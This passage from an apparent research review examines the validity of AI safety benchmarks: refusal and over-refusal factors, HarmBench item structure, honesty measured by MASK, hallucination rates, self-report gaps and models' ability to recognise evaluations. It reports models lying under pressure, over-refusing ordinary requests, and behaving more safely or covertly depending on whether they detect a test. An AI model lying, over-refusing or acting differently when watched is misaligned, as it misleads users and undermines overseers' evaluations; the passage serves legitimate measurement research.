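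A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance and fit the data poorly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.97. The researchers named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm.

The first factor is the easiest to interpret. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated 0.89 with each other. OR-Bench-Hard, an over-refusal test on which higher scores mean less over-refusal, had correlations between −0.77 and −0.67 with them. Desai and colleagues found a similar but weaker negative relationship.

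The other two factors are less certain, because each rests mainly on two benchmarks and the factors also divide the benchmarks by how they are scored:

| Factor | Main benchmarks | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | a language model judges the answer |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | a similarity measure; a classifier |
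| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | matching strings of text |

AdvBench tests refusal of harmful requests, so it would be expected to group with HarmBench. Instead, it groups with the only other benchmark scored by string matching, which looks like a method effect. Rescoring AdvBench with a language model as judge would be a simple way to test this. If AdvBench then moved to the first factor, "contextual harm" would largely reflect how the benchmarks are scored.

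Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are cautious about the third factor for other reasons. One form of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. When they fitted a model directly to all 5,055 questions, adding a second dimension improved prediction a lot and adding a third improved it less. They treat "at least two" factors as the firm result and say that their factor names are "not necessarily validated constructs".

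They don't report the number of model families or adjust for shared ancestry. The full list of 192 models covers 36 developers, at most 32 of which made the 134 models. Alibaba made 36 of the 192, and some smaller developers' models, such as Hermes 3, are built on Llama. If the 134 have the same mix of developers as the full list, and models from the same developer have a similarity of 0.5 on each test, the effective sample size is only about 40 after allowing for unequal family sizes.

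Even with fewer than 134 independent models, correlations as strong as 0.89 would be distinguishable from chance, but the third factor might not be. Chance produces larger eigenvalues when there are fewer independent models, so a parallel analysis that counts all 134 as independent sets its threshold too low.

The factors also affect overall safety scores. The average correlation between HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18, so averaging them partly cancels out what they measure. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raises the average correlation to 0.78, and a short test can then reproduce the combined score much more accurately. But a model that refuses everything would then get the best possible score, so the combined score measures strictness rather than the good judgement developers want. A composite of benchmarks that partly cancel out may be the right way to measure that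 judgement, as long as its makers can justify the weights.

### Several kinds of refusal within HarmBench

The three-factor study gave each model a single ability on HarmBench. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether the benchmark supports this. They started with the HELM Safety suite, which reports an average over five datasets. Four of these could plausibly measure "harmful refusal", the tendency to decline harmful requests. On three of the four, the average pass rate was 92 to 94%, which left too little variation between models to analyse. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, was usable.

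HarmBench has standard items, which are direct harmful requests, contextual items, which place the request in a longer scenario, and copyright items, which ask for protected text. Stewart and colleagues fitted IRT models with one or more abilities to 80% of the answers that 81 language models gave to 398 items, then used them to predict the rest. The best IRT model with one ability assigned the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72% (log-loss 0.322). An IRT model with a separate ability for each type of item raised this to 77% (0.258) and predicted better in all five random splits of the data.

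Stewart and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that harmful refusal is a single dimension. The abilities for standard and contextual items correlated 0.785. The ability for copyright items correlated 0.451 with the standard ability and 0.603 with the contextual one, so the three are related but distinct. They suggest that copyright correlates less with the other two because reproducing a text depends mostly on having memorised it. A model that never learned a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, even if it doesn't refuse the request.

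Much of the improvement seems to come from the copyright items. Without them, using separate abilities for standard and contextual items still improved predictions in every split, but the typical probability rose only from about 74.6% to 75.7%. Hardy and colleagues found that even arbitrary groups of questions can improve a model's fit. The same control with shuffled labels would help show whether the small remaining difference is related to context.

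The second part of the audit tested for differential item functioning between developers. Only OpenAI (21 models) and Anthropic (11) had enough models to compare. Among models with the same overall HarmBench ability, 13 items favoured one developer's models over the other's. Matching models separately on each type of item left only one such item.

This suggests that most of the 13 differences arose from combining unlike items in one score, but Stewart and colleagues warn against taking it as proof. The separate abilities were estimated from the same items being tested, so the estimates may have absorbed real differences between the developers. Models from one developer also share training methods and are not independent test-takers, which may have inflated the original count of 13. The simulations used to set the threshold for flagging an item don't reproduce this dependence.

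Some of the 81 entries are the same model in different settings. DeepSeek-R1 appears with its reasoning shown and with it hidden, and Claude Opus 4 appears with and without extended thinking. The random splits held out individual answers rather than whole model families, so the training data often included a closely related model's answer to the same prompt. The result is therefore better evidence about these models than about models from a new developer.

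### What one safety score then means

Each of the three studies could detect only some of the ways a safety score can mislead. Ren and colleagues mostly used one number per benchmark, so they could show that a score correlates with capability but would have missed a mixture like the one in HarmBench. The other two studies could detect mixtures but included no capability tests, so some of their factors might largely reflect capability. This is most likely for truthfulness, because TruthfulQA scores correlated closely with capability across the 26 chat models.

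ETHICS, MT-Bench and the clear questions in BBQ look mostly like capability tests. Refusal and jailbreak benchmarks look less like them, since their correlations with capability are weaker and change sign between samples. HarmBench's main problem is that it mixes constructs, and an average of refusal and over-refusal tests has the same problem on a larger scale. None of the three studies resampled by model family, so any of their weaker correlations could change with a different set of models.

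Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, estimated a single safety ability for each of six benchmarks, including HarmBench, and reproduced the models' rankings almost perfectly (at least 0.97). This shows that the estimated ability agrees with the average score. The two would also agree if the average mixed refusal with memorisation, so the result doesn't contradict the audit.

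A single HarmBench score is a pass rate on a mixture of prompts. Suppose one model passes 90% of the standard and contextual items and 30% of the copyright items, while another passes 75% of each type. Both score 75% overall, but a company worried about help with cyberattacks would prefer the first model, while a publisher worried about models reproducing its books would prefer the second.

When a benchmark averages scores over several datasets, those that nearly every model passes have little effect on the ranking. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on Anthropic Red Team, one of the saturated datasets in HELM Safety. A large difference between two models' overall HELM Safety scores may therefore come mainly from one dataset, HarmBench.

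A safety score may reflect a moderation filter instead of the model's own behavior. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both received a perfect 1.00 because a moderation filter blocked the prompts before they reached the model. The filter protects customers whose access includes it, but the scores don't show how either model would have answered.

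## Honesty as distinct from accuracy

Accuracy measures whether a model's beliefs are true, while honesty measures whether its statements match its beliefs. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, a model that believes it is Sydney and answers "Sydney" is honest but inaccurate. A model that believes it is Canberra but answers "Sydney" to please the user is accurate but dishonest.

Developers often treat honesty and accuracy as the same thing. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic, which in 2023 described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models were "providing accurate and factual information". A model can improve on such a test just by learning more facts.

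### One test, three interpretations

TruthfulQA, the best-known test in this area, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It compares a model's answers with the truth rather than with the model's beliefs, so a model that repeats a misconception loses the same marks whether or not it believes it.

Three of the studies described earlier included TruthfulQA, and each gives a different impression of what it measures:

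| Study | Models | Other tests | Answer format | Result for TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor analysis of HELM (2023) | 29 early models | mostly capability tests | multiple choice | loading of 1.03 on the reasoning factor |
| *Safetywashing* (2024) | 26 chat models | 12 capability tests | multiple choice | correlation of 0.81 with capability |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) | 134 chat models | seven safety tests | free text | main test on a separate truthfulness factor |

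Before their analysis, Burnell and colleagues labelled TruthfulQA a test of domain knowledge. When it loaded on the reasoning factor instead, they gave the same explanation as for BBQ, that a model has to work out the answer and resist a stored association. But two OpenAI models dominated that factor, so any test on which those two were far ahead would have loaded highly on it.

The choice of tests also limits which factors can appear. TruthfulQA was the only honesty test in the HELM data, so no separate honesty factor could appear. The 2026 safety data had no capability tests, so its truthfulness factor might largely reflect capability.

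Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, the factor's other main test, which measures refusal of harmful requests. If TruthfulQA correlates 0.81 with capability, as in the 2024 study, and Do-Not-Answer correlates 0.64 (an invented figure), capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.81 × 0.64 = 0.52 between them. The factor could therefore arise without a trait of truthfulness.

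TruthfulQA also changed between the studies. In the 2026 version, models wrote their own answers, which software scored by similarity to reference answers. When the researchers collected answers from the same models again, the typical model's result changed on 25% of the TruthfulQA questions, compared with 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer. The result on a single TruthfulQA question therefore depends in good part on wording or chance, though much of this variation averages out over 817 questions.

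The relation between TruthfulQA scores and model size has reversed, although the questions stayed the same. Larger models at first did worse because they had picked up more misconceptions from their training text, but still larger models then did better. By 2024, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between TruthfulQA scores and capability even among base models, which have had no training in how to answer users. The multiple-choice version now looks mostly like a capability test. It is less clear whether the free-text version is one too, because none of these studies analysed it alongside capability tests.

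### How MASK separates belief from statement

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs. It has 1,500 examples, with 500 kept private to detect models trained on the public ones. Each example concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%).

The model first receives a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to state something false. For example, the prompt might ask it to write a press statement for a client who would be embarrassed by the true figure. In separate conversations, the researchers ask neutrally about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions to check that the model's answers are consistent. They count an answer as the model's belief only if it is consistent, so the method doesn't require models to believe things the way people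 do.

Another language model then reads each response and extracts the value it commits to, if any. A phrase like "some people say" doesn't count as a commitment. A program compares the values:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| consistently 11.4% | 11.4% | honest |
| consistently 11.4% | 4% | lie |
| consistently 11.4% | vague, or a refusal | evasion |
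| inconsistent, or "I don't know" | anything | no belief |

The program measures accuracy by comparing only the neutral answers with the truth. A model that consistently gave 15% in both settings would count as honest but inaccurate. The headline honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies, so evasion and lack of belief both raise it.

Most examples follow this procedure, but in one of the six types, the prompt supplies the facts and the researchers assume the model believes them. The researchers also don't check each answer for intent to deceive, but they tried to build it into the scenarios by avoiding obvious fiction and claims with no consequences. The automated procedure's verdicts matched the researchers' hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples.

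### Accuracy rises with scale and honesty does not

The published results cover 32 models from seven developers. Lying rates ranged from 13.1% for Llama-3.2-1B to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate of explicitly honest answers, at 47.6%.

Ren and colleagues compared the scores of 27 of the models with training compute. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.87 with compute, while the honesty score had a correlation of −0.60. Even if the models were independent, the true value of the honesty correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to −0.3. They are not independent, because most are versions of Llama or Qwen.

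The accuracy and honesty scores move in opposite directions even though they come from the same propositions and the same language model judge, which would tend to make them agree. This is good evidence of discriminant validity. Misread beliefs would also tend to make the scores agree, because if the judge records the wrong belief, an accurate model looks inaccurate and its honest statement looks like a lie, which lowers both scores.

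The negative sign is less certain than the difference, because a model without a belief can't lie. For Llama-3.2-1B, 73% of the examples ended in evasion or no belief, and all of them count towards its honesty score. The next table scores honesty in three ways, using the published percentages for all 32 models.

| Measure of honesty | Llama-3.2-1B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Rank correlation with accuracy |
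| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples without a lie (headline score) | 86.9% | 73.4% | −0.55 |
| Honest answers, out of all examples | 13.9% | 47.6% | 0.10 |
| Honest answers, out of honest answers and lies | 51.5% | 64.2% | −0.49 |

The small Llama model does better than Claude on the first measure and worse on the other two, but more accurate models are not clearly more honest on any of the three. When Ren and colleagues ran a similar check, leaving out examples where a model had no belief, the correlation between honesty and compute was still negative but weaker. The correlation disappeared when they ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted any lie among the ten. The evidence that scale didn't make these models more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them less honest.

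### Why a second honesty test is needed

A low or negative correlation with accuracy shows that MASK measures something other than accuracy, but it does not show that MASK measures honesty. Many pressure prompts give the model a role and a task, and a model that follows instructions well may lie more because it plays the role better. Others ask for disinformation, so a model that refuses most dubious requests will rarely lie in response. MASK scores might therefore partly reflect how readily a model follows instructions or refuses requests.

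Ren and colleagues offer some evidence against this. They asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether it had just lied, and its replies matched the benchmark's label in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or dishonest. But GPT-4o could see its earlier answer and may simply have checked it against the facts. Telling models to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B, which fits the honesty interpretation but could also reflect obedience.

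They also had models choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and hiding a product defect from a client. Models that placed more value on the honest outcomes lied less on MASK (a correlation of −0.52). This is the closest the paper comes to showing convergent validity, since the two measures use quite different methods. However, both could depend on the developer or on model size, and the paper doesn't report the correlation with either held constant.

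A stronger test would add a measure of honest behaviour that doesn't assign roles or request false text. For example, researchers could give a model a programming task it can't complete and check whether its final report admits the failure. If models that lie on MASK also hide their failures, and scores on the two tests correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of refusal or instruction following, obedience would be a much less plausible explanation for MASK scores.

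### How far existing tests agree

Researchers have rarely made this comparison. For example, honesty was not one of the seven safety concepts that Desai and colleagues compared.

*Safetywashing* allows an indirect comparison. Its sycophancy test correlated −0.67 with capability (higher scores mean less sycophancy), while TruthfulQA correlated 0.81. Assuming that both figures come from the same 26 chat models, the correlation between the two tests can't be higher than

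0.81 × (−0.67) + √((1 − 0.81²) × (1 − 0.67²)) ≈ −0.11

Models that were better at avoiding misconceptions tended to be worse at resisting the user's view. Researchers use tests of both abilities to study whether models tell the truth, but if the tests measured a single trait of honesty, their scores would have correlated positively.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on both MASK and DeceptionBench. DeceptionBench also examines the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, so the tests differ in method. But two models are far too few to show whether the tests rank models similarly.

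*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports strong agreement between a score for deceptive behaviour and one for deceptive intention. In most models, the two rose together as the problems got harder. The exception was o4-mini, whose scores on both were close to zero. Their agreement is weak evidence of convergence, because both scores come from the same task and difficulty could raise each independently. A correlation across levels of difficulty within one model also doesn't show that the two scores rank different models in the same order.

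### How often models guess

Another possible measure of honesty is whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. It reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate", which is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model guesses on the questions it doesn't get right. In the October 2026 results, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

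The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which makes it possible to work out fuller figures for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude's net score was 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |
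| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon, but Gemini was much more likely to abstain rather than give a wrong answer. Claude guessed about 69% of the time and Gemini 4%. Both models score 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so general capability can't account for a difference this large.

Less capable models can also have low rates. On an Artificial Analysis leaderboard from about September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, guessed least, at 1%. The rate can also change quickly between releases. Artificial Analysis found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

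These examples were chosen from the extremes, so they rule out a very close relation between guessing and capability but not a moderate one. Artificial Analysis had tested 86 models by the launch of version 1.1, enough to calculate the correlation between the two properly. It did report that net scores on its public and private questions correlated at 0.991 across those models. This shows that the test ranks models consistently, but not that it measures honesty.

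A low hallucination rate is also not the same as honesty. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question has a rate of 0%, even if it knows many of the answers. A model that states a falsehood it confidently believes counts as hallucinating, although it is honest by MASK's definition. Asking each question several times, as MASK does, would help separate guesses from settled false beliefs, since a model that is guessing should change its answer more often. Running MASK on the same 86 models would then show whether models that guess less when they don't know the answer also lie less when they do.

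### What models say about themselves

Asking models how honest they are would take much less work. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether models' self-descriptions match their behaviour. The study did not measure honesty, but its design is close to the one Campbell and Fiske proposed, in which several traits are each measured by more than one method.

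Earlier studies had mostly given models personality questionnaires written for people, so a mismatch between a model's answers and its behaviour might only have shown that human traits describe models badly. Contreras wrote 300 items about language model behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis of 240 of the items gave five traits. Four of them reappeared when Contreras left out one developer's models at a time, but the fifth, verbosity, changed considerably without OpenAI's models.

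To measure behaviour, Contreras gave the models 20 ordinary user prompts and collected 2,500 responses. Three language models rated every response for the five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows the correlations across models.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
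| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The self-reports fail Campbell and Fiske's first check, that two methods of measuring the same trait should agree well above zero. The average correlation is 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this by itself, since Contreras estimates that they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The failure is clearest for guardedness, the trait on which people and model judges agreed most. The models' self-reports of guardedness had no detectable relation to either set of ratings.

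Verbosity did best, but its interval also includes zero. Self-reported verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. The result for any one trait is uncertain because the sample had 25 models, some of them closely related. The 20 prompts may also have given models too few chances to show some traits.

The questionnaire's items for the same trait agreed closely, with a reliability of at least 0.93, and models gave stable answers from one run to the next. But when Contreras replaced the direct statements with short scenarios about the same behaviours, the models' rankings were unrelated to the original ones (an average correlation of −0.07). Much of the agreement between items may therefore be a method effect of the questionnaire format.

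The results for responsiveness show how a validation study could miss this problem. Self-reports correlated 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people, so a developer who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would have concluded that it worked. The difference between the correlations is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, uncorrected for testing several traits), but it is a good reason to include human ratings when validating a test of honesty, especially since MASK also relies on a language model to interpret the answers.

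## Situational awareness: one construct or several

An honesty test reveals little about how a model treats ordinary users if the model can distinguish the test from real use and behaves differently in the two. Researchers count the ability to make this distinction as part of situational awareness.

### What the term covers

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) defines a model as situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and has self-locating knowledge, meaning that it applies what it knows to itself. The paper illustrates self-locating knowledge with an actor with amnesia who reads in a newspaper that a certain actor needs daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until he realises that the story may be about him.

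Berglund and colleagues also propose a building block for situational awareness, out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts from training that aren't in the prompt. A model trained on text about a safety test could use this ability to pass the test on its first attempt. To measure the ability, they fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. For example, one document described Pangolin as Latent AI's chatbot, and another described it as answering in German. They then asked the models how Latent AI's chatbot would answer a question about the weather. The right response was in German, though the prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German. Models failed when each description appeared in only one wording. With 300 paraphrases of each, the models succeeded when the prompt named the chatbot and partly succeeded when it named only the company. Larger models did better.

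These abilities may not correlate across models. A model could have extensive knowledge of how developers test models without ever applying it to its own situation. A composite score, like the APGAR score, does not require its components to correlate. But anyone who says that one model is "more situationally aware" than another, without saying in what respect, is assuming that the abilities do.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

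*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai et al., 2024) introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). The dataset has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, which test a model on recalling facts about itself, identifying how it can affect the world, predicting its own behaviour, telling tests from deployment, recognising its own text, following instructions that depend on knowing what it is, and avoiding imitating human writers.

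All 16 models tested on the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) beat chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on some tasks. SAD scores correlated moderately with MMLU scores, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats as a reason to doubt that SAD measures situational awareness specifically. However, chat models did better than their base models on SAD but not on tests of general knowledge.

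The comparison with base models is good evidence that SAD measures something other than general knowledge, though not necessarily self-knowledge. Developers train chat models to say that they are language models, and a model can learn this as a stock reply.

A partial correlation could show whether two SAD categories still correlate among models with the same MMLU score. A positive partial correlation would not prove that the categories share a specific ability, because MMLU is an imperfect measure of general capability. Suppose that both categories correlate 0.8 with general capability, MMLU correlates 0.9 with it, and nothing else links the three scores. The partial correlation between the categories is then still 0.25.

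Chat training could have the same effect. If half the models are chat models, and chat training raises scores in both categories by one standard deviation, two otherwise unrelated categories will correlate 0.20 even among models with identical MMLU scores. Analysing chat models separately would remove this effect, but differences between developers' chat training would remain.

### Recognising a test

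Needham, Edkins and colleagues studied one of these abilities in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked whether each was a test. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one (guessing would score 0.5).

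Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall AUC of any model, 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Evaluations were easier to recognize in agentic transcripts, where the best model reached 0.95. On chat transcripts, people scored 0.819, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.789 and GPT-4.1 0.760. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the clues included vocabulary typical of tests, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges.

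A model can use such clues without understanding what a transcript is for. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested for this with 5,733 prompts that varied style and purpose separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual. The AUC of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 on the chat transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts. It had mostly recognised the style, since it was right on more than 90% of the benchmark-style test prompts but on almost none of the benchmark-style real requests. The best of the 32 models in this experiment reached an AUC of only 0.622.

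### Size and model generation

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for test recognition inside 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used a linear probe, which measures how far a model's internal activity points in a direction that separates tests from real use. The separation grew with model size, roughly following a power law. But they left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because they suspected those models had seen test data.

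*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and found no such law. In Gemma 2, the probe's AUC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and partly recovered. Two checks found no sign that Qwen had memorised test questions. Nayan and colleagues found that size had a weak effect on models' answers about the chat transcripts, with AUC rising by about 0.07 for a tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning raised AUC by between 0.05 and 0.17.

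Newer commercial models seem to be better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. For each of three companies, the newest model had the highest AUC of that company's models (0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.83 for GPT-5.4). Some of the increase at Anthropic may reflect model size, because the comparison starts with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

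Scores from different sets of transcripts aren't comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on the 2025 transcripts but 0.76 on these. It also matters which model's conversations are used to represent real use. In a separate experiment with six models, which model wrote the real transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in how test-like they seemed, and every model judged those written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the least test-like.

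Training can also change how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it is being tested. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model that differed only in that one had about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. That version mentioned being tested roughly twice as often.

However, how often a model says unprompted that it may be in a test is a different measure from how well it recognises tests when asked. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 voiced this suspicion slightly less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was slightly better at recognising tests when asked.

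### Whether the abilities go together

No published study seems to have measured self-knowledge, test recognition and out-of-context reasoning on the same large set of models and then removed general capability. Nayan and colleagues come closest. They compared six measures related to test recognition across 32 to 36 open models, and only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. These are three of the correlations with recognition of the chat transcripts:

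| Other measure | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Recognition when style and purpose vary separately | −0.18 |
| Strength of the internal signal found by a probe | −0.11 |
| How much framing changes compliance with harmful requests | −0.79 |

The first two rows are failures of convergent validity. If the models were independent, a correlation of −0.18 across 32 of them would be compatible with a true value from about −0.50 to 0.18, which excludes a strong positive relation. The uncertainty is larger than this range because the models come from only seven families and each Qwen3 model appears twice, with and without extended reasoning. Controlling for capability is unlikely to raise these correlations, because if both measures rise with capability, removing its effect lowers the correlation between them further.

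The lack of a control for capability matters more for the −0.79 correlation. Models that recognised tests better changed their behaviour less when the framing of a harmful request changed. The correlation was still −0.77 after controlling for parameter count, but parameter count is a poor proxy for capability. More capable models might both recognise tests better and respond more consistently, without either ability affecting the other.

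Manek's results also show little agreement between methods. Each of the 11 models classified the same 400 SAD questions that the probe was scored on. From the published figures, the rank correlation between the probe's AUC and the models' accuracy is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Llama-3.2-1B had the highest probe AUC, but its accuracy was near chance.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared a probe's results with what six models wrote in response to each prompt. The two measures never correlated more strongly than 0.19. These low correlations are weaker evidence of separate abilities than they seem, because every prompt came from the MASK honesty test and at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. With so little variation, even two good measures of the same thing could hardly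 correlate. The correlations also describe differences between prompts within one model, so they can't show whether the measures rank models similarly.

The evidence so far therefore suggests that even test recognition is not a single ability, at least in open models. It is unknown whether self-knowledge and out-of-context reasoning correlate with test recognition. SAD's category scores could help answer part of that question, but 16 models are too few for a precise estimate. A partial correlation of 0.40 across 16 independent models would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.76.

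### A study that would settle it

The study should measure each ability in several formats, as Campbell and Fiske proposed. It also needs a control for ordinary knowledge about AI, so that a model can't pass as self-aware just by knowing a lot about language models. One possible design is:

| | Multiple choice | Written answer | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-knowledge | choose which inputs it can process | describe its own limits | follow an instruction meant only for models like it |
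| Test recognition | classify a transcript | explain what a transcript is for | raise the possibility of a test during a task |
| Out-of-context reasoning | choose an invented chatbot's reply | write the reply | do a task by a rule found only in the training documents |
| Knowledge of other models (control) | choose which inputs another model can process | describe another model's limits | choose a suitable model for a task |

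The recognition tests should vary style and purpose separately. The out-of-context tests require researchers to fine-tune every model on the same invented documents, which limits the study mainly to open models. Researchers should estimate general capability from a broad set of benchmarks that excludes these tests, and they should also control for instruction following.

The number of model families matters more than the number of models. An 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.50 requires about 30 independent families, and the same chance of detecting one of 0.30 requires about 86. Desai and colleagues had 31 families, so a study of that size could detect a strong common ability but would often miss a modest one. This study should also resample whole families, as they did.

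If situational awareness is one construct, tests of different abilities should correlate after these controls even when their formats differ, and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with the tests about other models. If it is several constructs, only tests of the same ability should correlate. If only tests in the same format correlate, that would be a method effect.

### How test recognition can make safety tests agree

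Test recognition can also be a method effect. Suppose two models behave safely on 95% of prompts they recognise as tests and on 70% of all others. If one recognises 20% of test prompts and the other recognises 80%, they will score 75% and 90% respectively. The second model will look safer on every safety test that is equally recognisable, but the two are equally safe in real use, as long as neither mistakes real prompts for tests.

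Across many models, this makes otherwise unrelated tests correlate. If recognition rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, they add variation with a standard deviation of 5 points (0.20 × 25) to both scores. If each test also measures an unrelated safety trait with a standard deviation of 5 points, the two tests correlate at 5² / (5² + 5²) = 0.50. A mathematics test would not share this correlation if recognising a test doesn't help a model solve the problems. The safety tests would then seem to show both convergent and discriminant validity. Switching from multiple choice to written answers wouldn't reveal the problem if models could recognise both formats as tests.

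Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. OpenAI says this recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites a finding that models which mention tests more often also tend to behave more safely.

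The direction of the effect is less predictable than in the example. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. Recognizing a test could therefore raise scores on one safety test and lower them on another, which would reduce the agreement between them. This may be one reason Desai and colleagues found weak agreement among safety benchmarks, though the weak agreement could also mean that recognition had little influence on their models.

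Telling models about a test is not a clean way to measure how test awareness affects their behavior. Across 35 models, Nayan and colleagues found that average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when they told the models in the prompt that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they instead told them that the situation was real. Either statement may simply make a model more careful.

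A better check is to write each safety test in two versions, one obviously a test and one closely resembling real use, and confirm that models find the second harder to recognise as a test. If two safety tests correlate 0.50 in the obvious versions and close to zero in the realistic ones, recognition probably produced most of the correlation. The effect on correlations would also disappear if every model recognised every test, because recognition would then no longer distinguish the models, but the scores could still overstate how safely all of them behave in real use. Current models may be approaching this point. On some of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined, three leading models classified items as tests more than 83% of the time on average.
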